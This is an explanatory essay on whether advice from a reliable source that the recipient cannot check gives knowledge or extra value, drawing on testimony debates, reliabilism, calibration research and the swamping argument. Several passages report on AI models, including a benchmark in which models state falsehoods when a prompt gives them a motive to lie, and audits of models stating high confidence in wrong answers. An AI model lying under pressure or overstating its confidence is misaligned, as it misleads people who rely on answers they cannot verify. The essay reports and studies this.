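# The value of correct advice from a reliable source that the recipient cannot verify

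## Advice, reliability and what it means to be unable to check an answer

People often have to act on answers they cannot check, as when a patient takes the tablets a doctor prescribes or a programmer pastes in the fix an AI system suggests. Philosophers ask whether an answer taken on someone's word can amount to knowledge, decision theorists ask what advice is worth, and psychologists measure how closely people's trust in an adviser matches the adviser's quality. All of this work involves a source (the person, instrument or AI system that gives the answer) and a recipient (the person who must decide whether to believe the answer or act on it).

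A traveller at a fork asks two guides which road leads to the town. Both say "left", and left is correct. One guide is right about such forks 90% of the time, and the other is right 60% of the time. The traveller has no map and no time to scout the roads, so he can't check the advice before setting out.

Does the traveller who believed the guides now know the way? If both guides correctly say "left", is the better guide's advice worth more? How much should the traveller trust each guide? Plato raised a version of this puzzle in the *Meno*, about a guide on the road to Larissa, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science begins its history of social epistemology (the study of how people get knowledge through one another) with that passage.

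The guides look quite different to a traveller who has heard the two figures, but otherwise they are two strangers who happen to agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a driver who also lacks this kind of information. The driver hears about the traffic on one highway from Rebecca, a reliable speaker, and about another highway from Umar, an unreliable one, but cannot tell that Rebecca is more reliable and so has no reason to prefer either speaker.

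The traveller's position is a common one. The philosopher Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed things he believed without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburetor, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that somebody who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than somebody who took experts' word. *Knowledge from Scientific Expert Testimony Without Epistemic Trust* (Leefmann and Lesle, 2018) puts a government minister with a strategy adviser and a judge with a forensic expert in the same position as a patient. Some advice only saves the recipient from looking something up, but people mostly go to a specialist with questions they can't judge for themselves,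 so they can't judge the answers either.

AI systems have widened the range of questions on which people receive advice they cannot check. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that people now use language models for personal and highly specialised advice, often in place of a search engine. A model usually returns an answer rather than a set of pages that the user can compare.

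### What a recipient may be unable to check

An answer is unverifiable for a recipient who cannot check it with reasonable effort and expense before having to decide. Whether an answer is unverifiable therefore depends on the person and the deadline as well as on the answer. A shepherd who grazes the valley could check "left" from memory, and the traveller could check it by walking the path, given a free afternoon. Goldman (2001) uses the same restriction in *Experts*. His novices could in principle become experts, but time, cost or ability prevents them from doing so before they must decide.

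"Unable to check" can also mean unable to check the answer itself, the reasoning behind it, or the source's track record, meaning its past answers whose correctness somebody has established. A patient whose doctor names the cause of an irregular heartbeat has no way of checking the diagnosis. A taxpayer can follow every sentence of an accountant's explanation of why a deduction is allowed and still have no idea whether the explanation is sound. A visitor who asks a passer-by the way to a hotel doesn't know how often this passer-by gets directions right.

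People can be unable to check reasoning to different degrees. Hardwig could understand studies of how the mass media affect voters but lacked the training in research methods to assess them. He could not even read the books that supported his belief in relativity. Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric for a novice who does not understand it, and epistemically esoteric for a novice who understands it but cannot tell whether it is true. Novices are likely to feel informed only when they understand the statement.

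People can sometimes check an answer without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, settled nine of the open conjectures in geometric analysis it was given. Each solution has a version in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Someone who cannot follow the argument can run the checker to confirm that the formal theorem holds, given its stated assumptions. But the checker cannot confirm that the theorem expresses what the mathematicians meant to ask. Two other answers from the model were correct for the questions as written, but only because the written versions had left out a condition. One of these questions allowed a quantity to be set to zero, which made the equation trivial.

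Some advice can be checked before acting on it, and some only afterwards. A driver whose service station attendant says the oil is fine can pull out the dipstick. An answer that is so easy to check is not unverifiable, even if few drivers bother. Most people cannot say what will get a dead air-conditioning system running again, but once a technician has tried a remedy, anybody in the room can feel whether it worked. Goldman generalises from cases like this one, arguing that a layperson may be unable to check a statement at one time even though everyone can check it at another. He gives the example of a forecast that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only specialists can assess the forecast today, but on that day people in the street will be able to check it by looking up.

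Sometimes the recipient can never check the advice. A mechanic says a part needs replacing, the customer pays, and the car runs, but it might have run just as well after a minor adjustment. Economists use the term credence goods for goods and services where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. This shows the customer that the mechanic changed the part, but a customer who doesn't know how to inspect it still can't tell whether it was faulty. Consumers of expert services often cannot verify what they received even after using it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020).

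People who cannot check advice may receive a lot of unnecessary treatment or repairs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite an older US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of auto repairs were unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The Swiss figure fits the idea that patients who can judge a recommendation receive fewer needless operations, though doctors' families may just be healthier. The repair estimate also implies that somebody could judge the repairs, so advice that one recipient can never verify may be verifiable by someone else.

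The timing matters because track records consist of checks made after the event. The traveller cannot test "left" before setting out but will find out on the road whether it was right, as did everyone who asked the same guides before. Those earlier results are how someone could know that one guide is right 90 times in 100. If nobody had ever been able to tell whether a guide was right, the figures 90 and 60 might still be true, but nobody would have grounds for stating them.

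### Reliability, calibration and honesty

Reliability is how often a source is right on a stated class of questions. The number means little without the class. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on testimony gives the example of friends, who are probably very good at reporting what music they like but may be much less reliable on politics. Even within a narrow subject, an overall figure can hide large differences. Suppose 80 of the better guide's 100 forks were on main roads, where the guide was right at 78, and 20 were on forest tracks, where the guide was right at 12. The guide's overall reliability is 90%, but a traveller on a forest track needs the figure for forest tracks, which is 60%, the same as the weaker guide's average.

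How much a record of correct answers shows also depends on the number of possible answers. At a fork with two roads, a coin is right half the time, so a guide who is right 60 times in 100 is only a little better. A doctor who picked an effective medicine from among thousands 60 times in 100 would be showing a great deal of skill. Goldman uses this contrast to explain why success on questions with very many possible answers is such good evidence of expertise. He also holds that expertise includes a capacity to answer new questions as well as a stock of correct old answers. Reliability likewise extends to new questions. The traveller cares whether the guide is right at this fork, and the guide's record at other forks is evidence of that.

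Many sources also say how sure they are, and this brings in a separate quality, the source's own calibration. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, give the standard definition: a calibrated source is one whose statements come true, over the long run, as often as the probabilities it assigns them. Of the claims it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are true. If only 70% are, the source is overconfident; if 95% are, it is underconfident. In symbols, let C be the stated confidence and let Z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Perfect calibration then means

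Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C.

A well-calibrated source need not be right very often. A guide who states 60% confidence at every fork and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but still wrong 40 times in 100. A guide who is right more often, though not always, and claims certainty every time is overconfident, but may still be the better one to ask. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that stated confidence will help the recipient sort good answers from bad. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has no calibration error, even though its right and wrong answers then have identical scores.

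Conversely, forecasts can be far too high and still help rank problems. Before attempting the conjectures, the model in the study by Khaitan and colleagues forecast its chance of settling each one. Over the 87 problems in the main analysis, those forecasts averaged 62%, but the model settled about 10%. Still, a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, so a mathematician deciding where to spend effort could have made some use of them. The model had chosen the problems itself, keeping only those it rated at 50% or better, so the result does not show how it would rate problems it thought hard.

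Lichtenstein and colleagues found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people were overconfident, at least in laboratory tasks. Calibration also varies among current AI models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six labs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to calibrated in one of the two test conditions. Of 167 wrong answers across the six labs, 120 came with a stated confidence above 80%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions and reports that the most accurate was not the best calibrated, though the two leading models have the same Brier score to three decimal places. More tellingly, five of the 15 scored worse than a source that picks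 among the four options at random and states 25% confidence each time. The Brier score averages the squared distance between stated confidence and outcome, so it also rewards a source for separating its right answers from its wrong ones and does not measure calibration alone.

Honesty is distinct from accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests AI systems by comparing what a model states when a prompt gives it a motive to lie, what it appears to believe when a neutral prompt asks, and what is true. A model is honest if its statements match its apparent beliefs, and accurate if those beliefs are true. Larger models in the test were more accurate but not more honest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the failures dishonesty and incompetence, and puts the word "belief" in quotation marks when applying it to a machine.

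Honesty may require more than saying only what one believes. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that a speaker who does this can still be dishonest by telling the listener less than the exchange requires. A guide who says "left" without mentioning that the bridge is washed out would be an example.

Honest mistakes and lies both lead the traveller to take a wrong turning. A confused guide may err at any fork, but a guide whose cousin keeps an inn on the right-hand road will mislead travellers at this fork in particular, and the guide's record at other forks will not reveal this.

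### Trust, reliance and deference

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean several things that a recipient does or feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats it as an attitude and reports that most philosophers take it to involve reliance "plus some extra factor", though they disagree about the factor. Philosophers usually distinguish trust from mere reliance by how people react when let down. A person who relied on an alarm clock that broke is disappointed, but a person whose friend promised to wake them and did not bother may feel betrayed. People also normally trust someone to do a particular thing, just as a source is reliable about a particular class of questions.

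If trust requires the possibility of betrayal, it is doubtful that anybody can trust a thermometer or a language model. But deciding how much to trust each guide requires only a less demanding attitude, which one can have toward any kind of source. This is the expectation, more or less strong, that the source will be right about the relevant kind of question. It is close to what philosophers call the risk-assessment view of trust. Critics object that this view leaves out what separates trust from mere reliance. The objection is fair for friendship and promises, but less damaging when the issue is which road to take.

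A recipient relies on a source by adopting its advice or acting on it, whatever the recipient feels about the source. With night coming on, a traveller who thinks poorly of both guides may still go left, because the advice to go left is the only information available. Another may fully trust the better guide but stay at the inn. An experimenter who counts how often people follow advice is therefore measuring reliance, and needs other evidence, such as a questionnaire, to draw conclusions about trust.

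Deference goes further than reliance, because a person who defers lets the source's opinion settle their own opinion or decision. Suppose the traveller has noticed fresh cart tracks on the right-hand road, but the guide says to go left. If the traveller weighs the guide's advice against the tracks and decides to go left, they have relied on the guide without deferring. A traveller who defers gives the tracks no weight. Hardwig thought that laypeople cannot rationally refuse to defer to those they acknowledge as experts, and some later philosophers hold that an authority's word replaces the recipient's other reasons. Their opponents reply that it only adds a reason, though a very strong one, and that the tracks should still count for something.

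## Whether a recipient who cannot check an answer can come to know it

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that people can gain knowledge from what others tell them. As Gelfert notes in *Testimony* (2018), philosophers mostly argue about how and when this happens. They use "testimony" for any claim offered for others to believe, so a guide who tells a traveler to go "left" is giving testimony, just as a witness in court is.

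The traveller at the fork correctly believes that the left-hand road leads to the town. On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief, and a belief is justified, roughly, if the person has a good enough basis for it. Someone who guessed "left" would be right without knowing the way. Is a guide's word a good enough basis for a traveller who can't check it?

### Evidence first, or trust by default

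Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say that it is good enough only if the traveller has positive reasons to think the guide reliable. These reasons must not rest in the end on more testimony. The name comes from the idea that learning from others reduces to perception, memory and inference. A traveller who met the reductionist's demand could argue:

1. The guide said that the left-hand road leads to the town.
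2. This guide is usually right about such forks.
3. So the left-hand road leads to the town.

Hearing the guide establishes premise 1, but premise 2 is harder to establish. A traveller who learned from an innkeeper that the guide is right 90% of the time has support for premise 2 only if they have reason to believe the innkeeper. At some point the reasons have to come from what the traveller has seen and remembers.

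Global reductionists would replace premise 2 with the claim that people mostly say true things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony, the philosopher Coady objects that nobody has checked enough reports about history, medicine or biology to establish that claim at first hand, and that checking one person's word against another's is circular. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, agrees that global reductionism looks hopeless, because children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting what adults say. She defends a local version, in which the hearer needs evidence only about the particular speaker and statement.

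Fricker first proposes that a speaker is trustworthy if, were the speaker to say that P on this occasion, P would be true. She rejects the weaker condition that either the speaker does not say P or P is true. Someone who already knew that the correct way was left would know that a habitual liar who happened to say "left" met this weaker condition, without knowing anything about the liar. Trustworthiness has to be a fact about the speaker, so a guide isn't trustworthy merely because today's answer is true.

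Non-reductionists hold that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them. They lose this right only if they have a defeater, a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Thomas Reid compared testimony with perception, which people also trust without first proving it reliable. He thought people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe one another and to sense when not to believe. Under Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle, people are entitled to accept any statement that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons against it. Burge does not base this entitlement on experience of how often speakers are right. Richard Foley likewise holds that other people's opinions have a "fundamental authority" even when the hearer has no information about their reliability.

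Fricker sets out one of the main arguments for such a right in order to attack it:

1. People can and often do gain knowledge through testimony.
2. Hearers cannot generally get independent confirmation that a given speaker is trustworthy.
3. So people gain knowledge through testimony only if hearers have a default right to trust.
4. So hearers have such a right.

Fricker accepts premise 1 and denies premise 2. For example, someone who has confirmed many of a speaker's earlier statements has evidence about whether the next one is true. She describes her reply as half of a refutation, because it removes an argument for the default right without showing that no such right exists. The reply is also little help to a traveller who meets the guide only once.

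Local reductionism has difficulty explaining why a visitor to a new country seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to the hotel, since the visitor knows next to nothing about the speaker. Three-year-olds are also a difficulty, because they have not lived long enough to confirm that their parents are reliable. Goldman suspects that children have more evidence than this, because early conversation is mostly about things in view. If an adult mentions a toy under the piano, the child can see both the toy and the adult looking at it.

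The default right to believe what one is told is hard to defend when the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, and reads in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it seems irrational.

The visitor knows how people generally behave when a stranger asks the way, whereas the finder has no idea what aliens write in notebooks. This suggests that a recipient needs some evidence, but that it can be slight and can be about a kind of speaker rather than the individual. Lackey's view is similar. She requires the speaker to be reliable and the hearer to have enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational.

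### Whether trust in an expert has to be blind

Hardwig holds that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts but that their reliance on experts is blind, or at least partially blind. Goldman objects that this looks like a different sort of scepticism, because if reliance is blind, a patient apparently cannot be rationally justified in trusting a doctor, even if the patient gains knowledge.

Goldman replies that people who cannot assess a statement can often assess the person who makes it. Suppose a stranger in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which you understand but have never considered. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the speaker turns out to be a mathematics professor you know of or a nine-year-old child. In another example, you are resting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each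 passing car. You have some justification for believing the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

The hearer does not check the answer in either example. Learning that the speaker is a professor strengthens the case for believing the theorem, and seeing the blindfold defeats the case for believing the car-spotter. Burge and Foley can accept this, because they grant only a default right to believe, which other evidence can strengthen or cancel. But the default right does not settle whom to believe when speakers disagree. If one guide said "left" and the other said "right", the traveller would have a default right to believe each of them but could not reasonably believe both. Only evidence about the guides could favour one over the other, and Goldman goes on to distinguish five kinds of such evidence.

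### Process reliabilism

Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about what the traveller needs in the way of reasons. Process reliabilists ask instead how the traveller's belief came about. Goldman developed the theory in 1979, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives its two main principles, which amount to this:

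- If a reliable belief-forming process produced a person's belief, the belief is justified. This principle fits beliefs, such as those from perception, that do not depend on other beliefs.
- If the process worked on other beliefs, as inference does, the new belief is justified provided that those beliefs were justified and the process is conditionally reliable. A conditionally reliable process usually gives true results when its inputs are true.

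A process is reliable if a high proportion of the beliefs it produces, or would produce in realistic circumstances, are true. Goldman left the threshold vague. It can be below 100%, so some justified beliefs are false, but it must be well above 50%. Believing a guide who is right 60% of the time would presumably not be reliable enough, but believing one who is right 90% of the time might be.

Other reliabilists apply the idea directly to knowledge. In the simplest version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* states, a person knows that P if and only if the person believes P, P is true, and a reliable process formed the belief. This version needs at least one amendment, because Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a well-founded belief can be true only by luck. In one such case, Smith has excellent but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and concludes that either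 Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true, though few would say that Smith knows it.

On either version, people can know something without any evidence that their process is reliable. The stock example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones very accurately but cannot say how. Many philosophers find it plausible that she knows the sex of each chick. If she does, being unable to give reasons does not by itself prevent someone from knowing. A traveller who cannot say why the guide should be right may then know the way too, provided that the relevant process is reliable.

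### Whose process has to be reliable

A guide who tells a traveller to go left has worked out or remembered the route, and the traveller then decides to accept the answer. Most reliabilists have considered only what happens in the believer's own head, so for them the traveller's justification depends on the reliability of the traveller's habit of accepting such answers.

Sanford Goldberg argues that this leaves something out. In his example, Wilma has long known Fred to be a highly reliable speaker, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one version, Fred knows this. In the other, he makes it up, for the first time in his life, and Barney happens to have been there. Everything in Wilma's mind is the same in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first. Goldberg concludes that the process that produces her belief includes what happens in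 Fred's mind as well as in hers.

A reliabilist who judges justification only by Wilma's own thinking can reply that her belief is justified in both versions, but that in the bad one it is true only by luck, like Smith's. Goldberg therefore offers a case without that kind of luck. An informant sees something under conditions that make the observation slightly less reliable than justification requires, and reports it correctly. Goldberg thinks that the hearer does not know, and that the reason must be that the hearer's belief is not justified. This case is weaker evidence, because intuitions about a slightly unreliable observation are less firm than intuitions about a liar.

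There is also an arithmetical reason to include the source. Let r be the source's reliability, a the chance that the recipient accepts a true answer, and b the chance that the recipient accepts a false one. The proportion of accepted answers that are true is

ra / (ra + (1 − r)b).

A traveller who is good at spotting bad advice might accept 90% of the weaker guide's true answers and 45% of the false ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers would be true, although the guide is right only 60% of the time. But if the traveller can't tell true answers from false ones at all, a equals b and the formula reduces to r, so the accepted answers are exactly as reliable as the guide.

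How close real hearers come to that limit is disputed. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian 2010) uses research on how people detect deception to argue, against Fricker, that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Other philosophers and psychologists interpret the evidence differently. The research also concerns how well people spot lies, so it doesn't show that they would gain nothing from considering a speaker's qualifications or past results.

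Even if the recipient's knowledge depends partly on the source, the source may not have to believe the answer. On the transmission view, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has it. Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but does not believe them. She tells her fourth-grade pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils seem able to come to know this from Stella, although she does not know it herself because she does not believe it.

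Stella is a good source because what she says matches the textbooks, which are reliable on this subject. Ólafsson (2025), in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission*, holds that testimonial knowledge requires a genuine epistemic achievement somewhere in the chain, though it may be something less than knowledge. In Stella's case, the biologists could supply that achievement. The example also suggests that a source without beliefs, such as an instrument, could pass on knowledge, whether or not its output counts as testimony (which is disputed for AI systems).

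### One belief, many processes

Even reliabilists who agree about whose thinking counts face the generality problem. Any belief results from a particular sequence of events, which belongs to many types of process that can differ in reliability. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman illustrated the problem with Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and believes there is a maple tree near the house. The process that produced his belief could be classed as perception, vision, vision in good light, or recognising maples from a certain distance.

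These are some of the possible descriptions for a traveller who follows the better guide. The figures for road types come from the guide's separate records on main roads and forest tracks, and the first row assumes the traveller is equally likely to meet either guide.

| Process that produced the traveller's belief | Proportion of true answers |
|---|---|
| Believing whichever of the two guides one meets | 75% |
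| Believing the better guide | 90% |
| Believing the better guide on a main road | 97.5% |
| Believing the better guide on a forest track | 60% |

The weaker guide's standing can change in the same way. Suppose that 20 of this guide's 100 forks were near the guide's own village, and that 19 of the answers there were right, compared with 41 of the other 80. The guide is still right 60% of the time overall, but 95% of the time near the village. A traveller who asks there has a better claim to know than one who asks the guide with the better overall record on a forest track. If the description is narrow enough to include only this answer at this fork this morning, the proportion is 100% if the answer is right, so every true belief would count as reliably formed. A reliabilist who chooses a description to fit a verdict already reached has not explained that verdict.

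One proposed solution relies on how people ordinarily describe the way beliefs are formed. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, reports experiments in which Jönsson showed people clips from the television series *CSI* and *CSI: Miami* and asked how a character had reached a conclusion. For 12 of the 16 prompts, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. In a follow-up experiment, one group rated how reliable the processes were, another rated how justified the beliefs were, and the two sets of ratings correlated strongly. The results suggest that people tend to agree on a description, but don't show that the description is correct.

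Jack Lyons proposes another solution, which describes the relevant process in terms from cognitive science. He takes it to be the information-processing procedure that produced the belief, together with factors, such as lighting and attention, that systematically affect how the procedure works.

Neither solution automatically distinguishes the two guides. Most people would probably say the traveller came to believe that left was correct because "a guide said so", which is true of both. If the guides sound equally sure, the traveller's mind presumably also processes their answers in the same way. The two cases differ only if the description of the process includes what went on in the guides' heads, as Goldberg proposes. Lyons's method, applied there, would then pick out a narrower process than "believing the better guide". Recalling a road that one walks every week and guessing about a forest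 track are different procedures, so the 90% average might not be the reliability of either.

People can sometimes judge that a process is reliable without settling how to describe it. Goldman imagines Henry watching Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots. Henry can conclude that she has a reliable technique even though he couldn't say exactly what it is. Someone who has followed a guide's results over many journeys is in a similar position, but a newly arrived traveller hasn't seen any of those results.

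### Norman, Truetemp and the guide

Laurence BonJour and Keith Lehrer devised the standard cases of people who are reliable but have no reason to think so. BonJour's Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence for or against having this power. He comes to believe, correctly, that the US president is in New York. In Lehrer's case, a surgeon implants a very accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head without telling him and connects it to a device that produces thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp suddenly believes that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside and doesn't check.

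Simple process reliabilism implies that both beliefs are justified, and BonJour thought this plainly wrong. If Norman believes that he is clairvoyant, he believes it for no reason, and so is irrational. If he does not believe this, as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, so he is irrational to keep believing that the president is in New York.

Some reliabilists accept the awkward verdict, which is easier to accept for knowledge than for justification. Goldman instead required that the believer have no defeater, and argued that Norman has one. Someone with a clairvoyant power would by now have noticed inexplicable beliefs that usually turned out to be true. Norman has not, so he has evidence that he lacks the power. Beddor tests this argument with Baby Norman, who believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen. A baby has had no chance to notice that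 such evidence is missing, and Beddor is inclined to think that Baby Norman's belief is justified.

Reliabilists have difficulty saying what a defeater is, because they want to explain good reasons in terms of reliability and so can't use good reasons to define it. Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person could have used another reliable process that would have led them not to hold it. Beddor describes Dina, who sees a red sculpture. A member of the museum staff tells her that it is a white sculpture under red lights, and then the curator tells her that the staff member is thinking of a different exhibit. Dina is then justified again in believing that the sculpture is red. But she could still have believed the staff member, who is generally reliable, so by Goldman's test her belief remains defeated.

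Other reliabilists appeal to proper function. They assess a process by how reliable it is in its normal conditions, meaning those in which it can perform its function. Vision has the function of tracking nearby objects because that is why we have it. Clairvoyance that arose by accident would have no such function, which would explain what is wrong with Norman's belief. Truetemp is harder to exclude, because the surgeon designed the device to register the temperature and it works as designed.

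A traveller who accepts a guide's answer, like Norman, has no evidence about this particular source. But the traveller knows that people who live near a road can usually say where it goes, while Norman has no grounds for thinking that anyone is clairvoyant and, if he is like most people, has heard of clairvoyants who turned out to be frauds. Goldman's argument against Norman also does not apply to the traveller, who met the guide a minute ago and would not expect to have seen signs of reliability yet.

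Some advice is much closer to these cases. If Truetemp told a passer-by that it was exactly 74.5 degrees, the passer-by would have good reason to doubt him, since people without instruments can't judge temperature so finely. This is true even though Truetemp would be right and is reliable. A recipient may also have no idea how reliable an answer is. Beddor adapts an example from Juan Comesaña in which a trainee doctor sees symptoms that only one disease can cause, but hasn't learned about the connection. The symptoms make the disease practically certain, but they do not seem to give the trainee any reason to believe the patient has it. Someone who got an answer from a reliable source of a wholly unfamiliar kind would be in much the same position.

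### A correct answer from a source not known to be reliable

A strict local reductionist will say that the traveller doesn't know the way after hearing either guide, unless the traveller has evidence that the guide is trustworthy. General knowledge about people who live near roads might provide that evidence. If so, it supports believing one guide as much as the other.

A non-reductionist would say that the traveller is justified in believing either guide because the traveller has no reason to doubt them. Non-reductionists who also accept the transmission view would add that the traveller knows the way only if the guide did. Hardwig would also allow that a traveller can gain knowledge from a guide who has it, though the traveller would know blindly.

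Reliabilists who count only the traveller's habit of acceptance must treat the two beliefs alike, because the habit is the same. Those who also count the source's method will say that the traveller who believed the better guide may know the way, but the one who believed the weaker guide does not. Adding a no-defeater condition doesn't change either result, since the traveller has no defeaters. Lackey's combined view gives the same result as counting the source's method, if the traveller has the modest reasons she requires.

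The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on testimony credits Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* with the main objection to separating the guides. If Rebecca and Umar, the two speakers with traffic news, seem equally good to the driver, how could the driver be justified in believing one and not the other? Goldman's later distinction between strong and weak justification weakens this objection. A belief is strongly justified if the process behind it is actually reliable, and weakly justified if people in the believer's community regard the process as reliable and the believer has no reason to disagree. If the community generally trusts guides and traffic reports, both speakers can give weak justification, but only the reliable one gives strong justification.

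A traveller who gains knowledge from the better guide does not thereby learn that the guide is reliable. In a case from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne believes whatever her petrol gauge shows, without any evidence that it works. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. It is, and each of her steps looks acceptable to a reliabilist, but she has plainly not tested it. The same problem arises for non-reductionists and anyone else who allows justification without prior evidence of reliability. One response is to disallow any investigation that could never have counted against its conclusion. A traveller who collects a hundred answers from the better guide but never walks any of the roads may know a hundred routes, but still has no evidence that this guide is better than the other.

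## Whether a correct answer is worth more because its source is reliable

Suppose one traveller asks only the better guide and another asks only the weaker one. Both are told to go left, do so and reach the town. Perhaps the first traveller knew the way and the second did not, but it is hard to say what the first gained from knowing it.

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well as knowledge does. Yet most people think knowledge is better to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes Plato's answer, which compares opinions to the statues of Daedalus that, in legend, ran away unless they were tied down. If the road at first seems to lead the wrong way, someone with only a true opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while someone who knows the way is more likely to keep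 going.

Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, accepts a modern version of this answer. He thinks a true belief is more likely to last if a reliable process produced it, which helps with anything that takes a long time. But he adds that the believer has to keep some record of where the belief came from, which matters a great deal for advice. The two travellers are on the same road and see the same bends, so if neither knows how good their guide is, they have equal reason to turn back. The traveller with the better guide will stay on the road longer because of the guide's word only if that traveller has some idea that the guide is usually right.

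"Know" also has a loose sense in which the puzzle doesn't arise. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, imagine counting how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. We would count everybody who has the information, wherever they got it. In this sense both travellers know the way. The puzzle is about the stricter sense, in which knowing takes more than having a true belief.

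### The swamping argument

Linda Zagzebski compares true beliefs to cups of coffee. One espresso machine usually makes good coffee and another usually makes bad coffee, but today both have made equally good cups. Someone who has tasted neither would choose the cup from the reliable machine, but someone who knows they taste the same has no reason to prefer it. In *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, Pritchard (2016) suggests that anyone who doubts this should ask whether they would pay more for the reliable machine's cup.

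Philosophers call the resulting argument the swamping argument, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Goldman and Olsson and Pritchard word it differently, but its main steps are these:

1. All that matters in inquiry is having true beliefs.
2. So the reliability of a process is valuable only as a means to true beliefs.
3. If a feature is valuable only as a means to some further good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
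4. So a reliably produced true belief is no more valuable than any other true belief.
5. Knowledge is reliably produced true belief.
6. So knowledge is no more valuable than any other true belief.

Line 1 is veritism, and line 5 is reliabilism in its simplest form. Line 3 is a general claim about value that applies to coffee as much as to beliefs.

Most philosophers who find line 6 unacceptable have rejected line 5. Pritchard argues that they should reject line 1 instead, because many rival accounts of knowledge lead to the same result. For instance, if justification matters only as a means to truth, a justified true belief is no better than any other true belief. In the case of the two travellers, the problem arises even without line 5, because line 4 already implies that the better guide's correct answer was worth no more than the weaker guide's, whatever knowledge turns out to be.

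Pritchard also thinks veritists can accept the conclusion. Veritism is a view about what is good from the standpoint of inquiry, so the argument shows at most that knowledge is no better than true belief from that standpoint. Knowledge could still have practical advantages, such as the steadiness Plato described.

A reliabilist could instead give up veritism and hold that reliability is good in itself. Brown (2012) says in *The Utility of Knowledge* that few people would find this plausible, since reliability seems to matter only because reliably formed beliefs are more likely to be true.

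Goldman and Olsson compare having $1,000 with having $1,000 and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. A chance of $1,000 is valuable only because $1,000 is valuable, but the ticket still makes the second option better because it offers a chance of additional money. They contrast it with a bank certificate for a lump of gold in a safe-deposit box. The certificate has a value of sorts, but adding its value to the gold's would count the same gold twice. Similarly, a guide's reliability adds nothing to the value of an answer that is already true, but it might add value through the guide's other answers.

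### The guide at the next fork

Goldman and Olsson build their main reply on this possibility. They call it the conditional probability solution. Let F stand for a person's getting further true beliefs of a similar kind. Their claim is that

P(F | the person knows that p) > P(F | the person merely believes truly that p).

The probabilities are objective ones, so the person need not be aware of them. The inequality holds, they argue, because of four facts about the world, which Olsson calls non-uniqueness, cross-temporal access, learning and generality:

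- Non-uniqueness means that problems of the same kind tend to come up again. The traveller will reach another fork.
- Cross-temporal access means that a method someone has used once tends to be available the next time. The guide is still there to ask.
- Learning means that people tend to use a method again if it has caused them no trouble.
- Generality means that a method that has been reliable tends to stay reliable.

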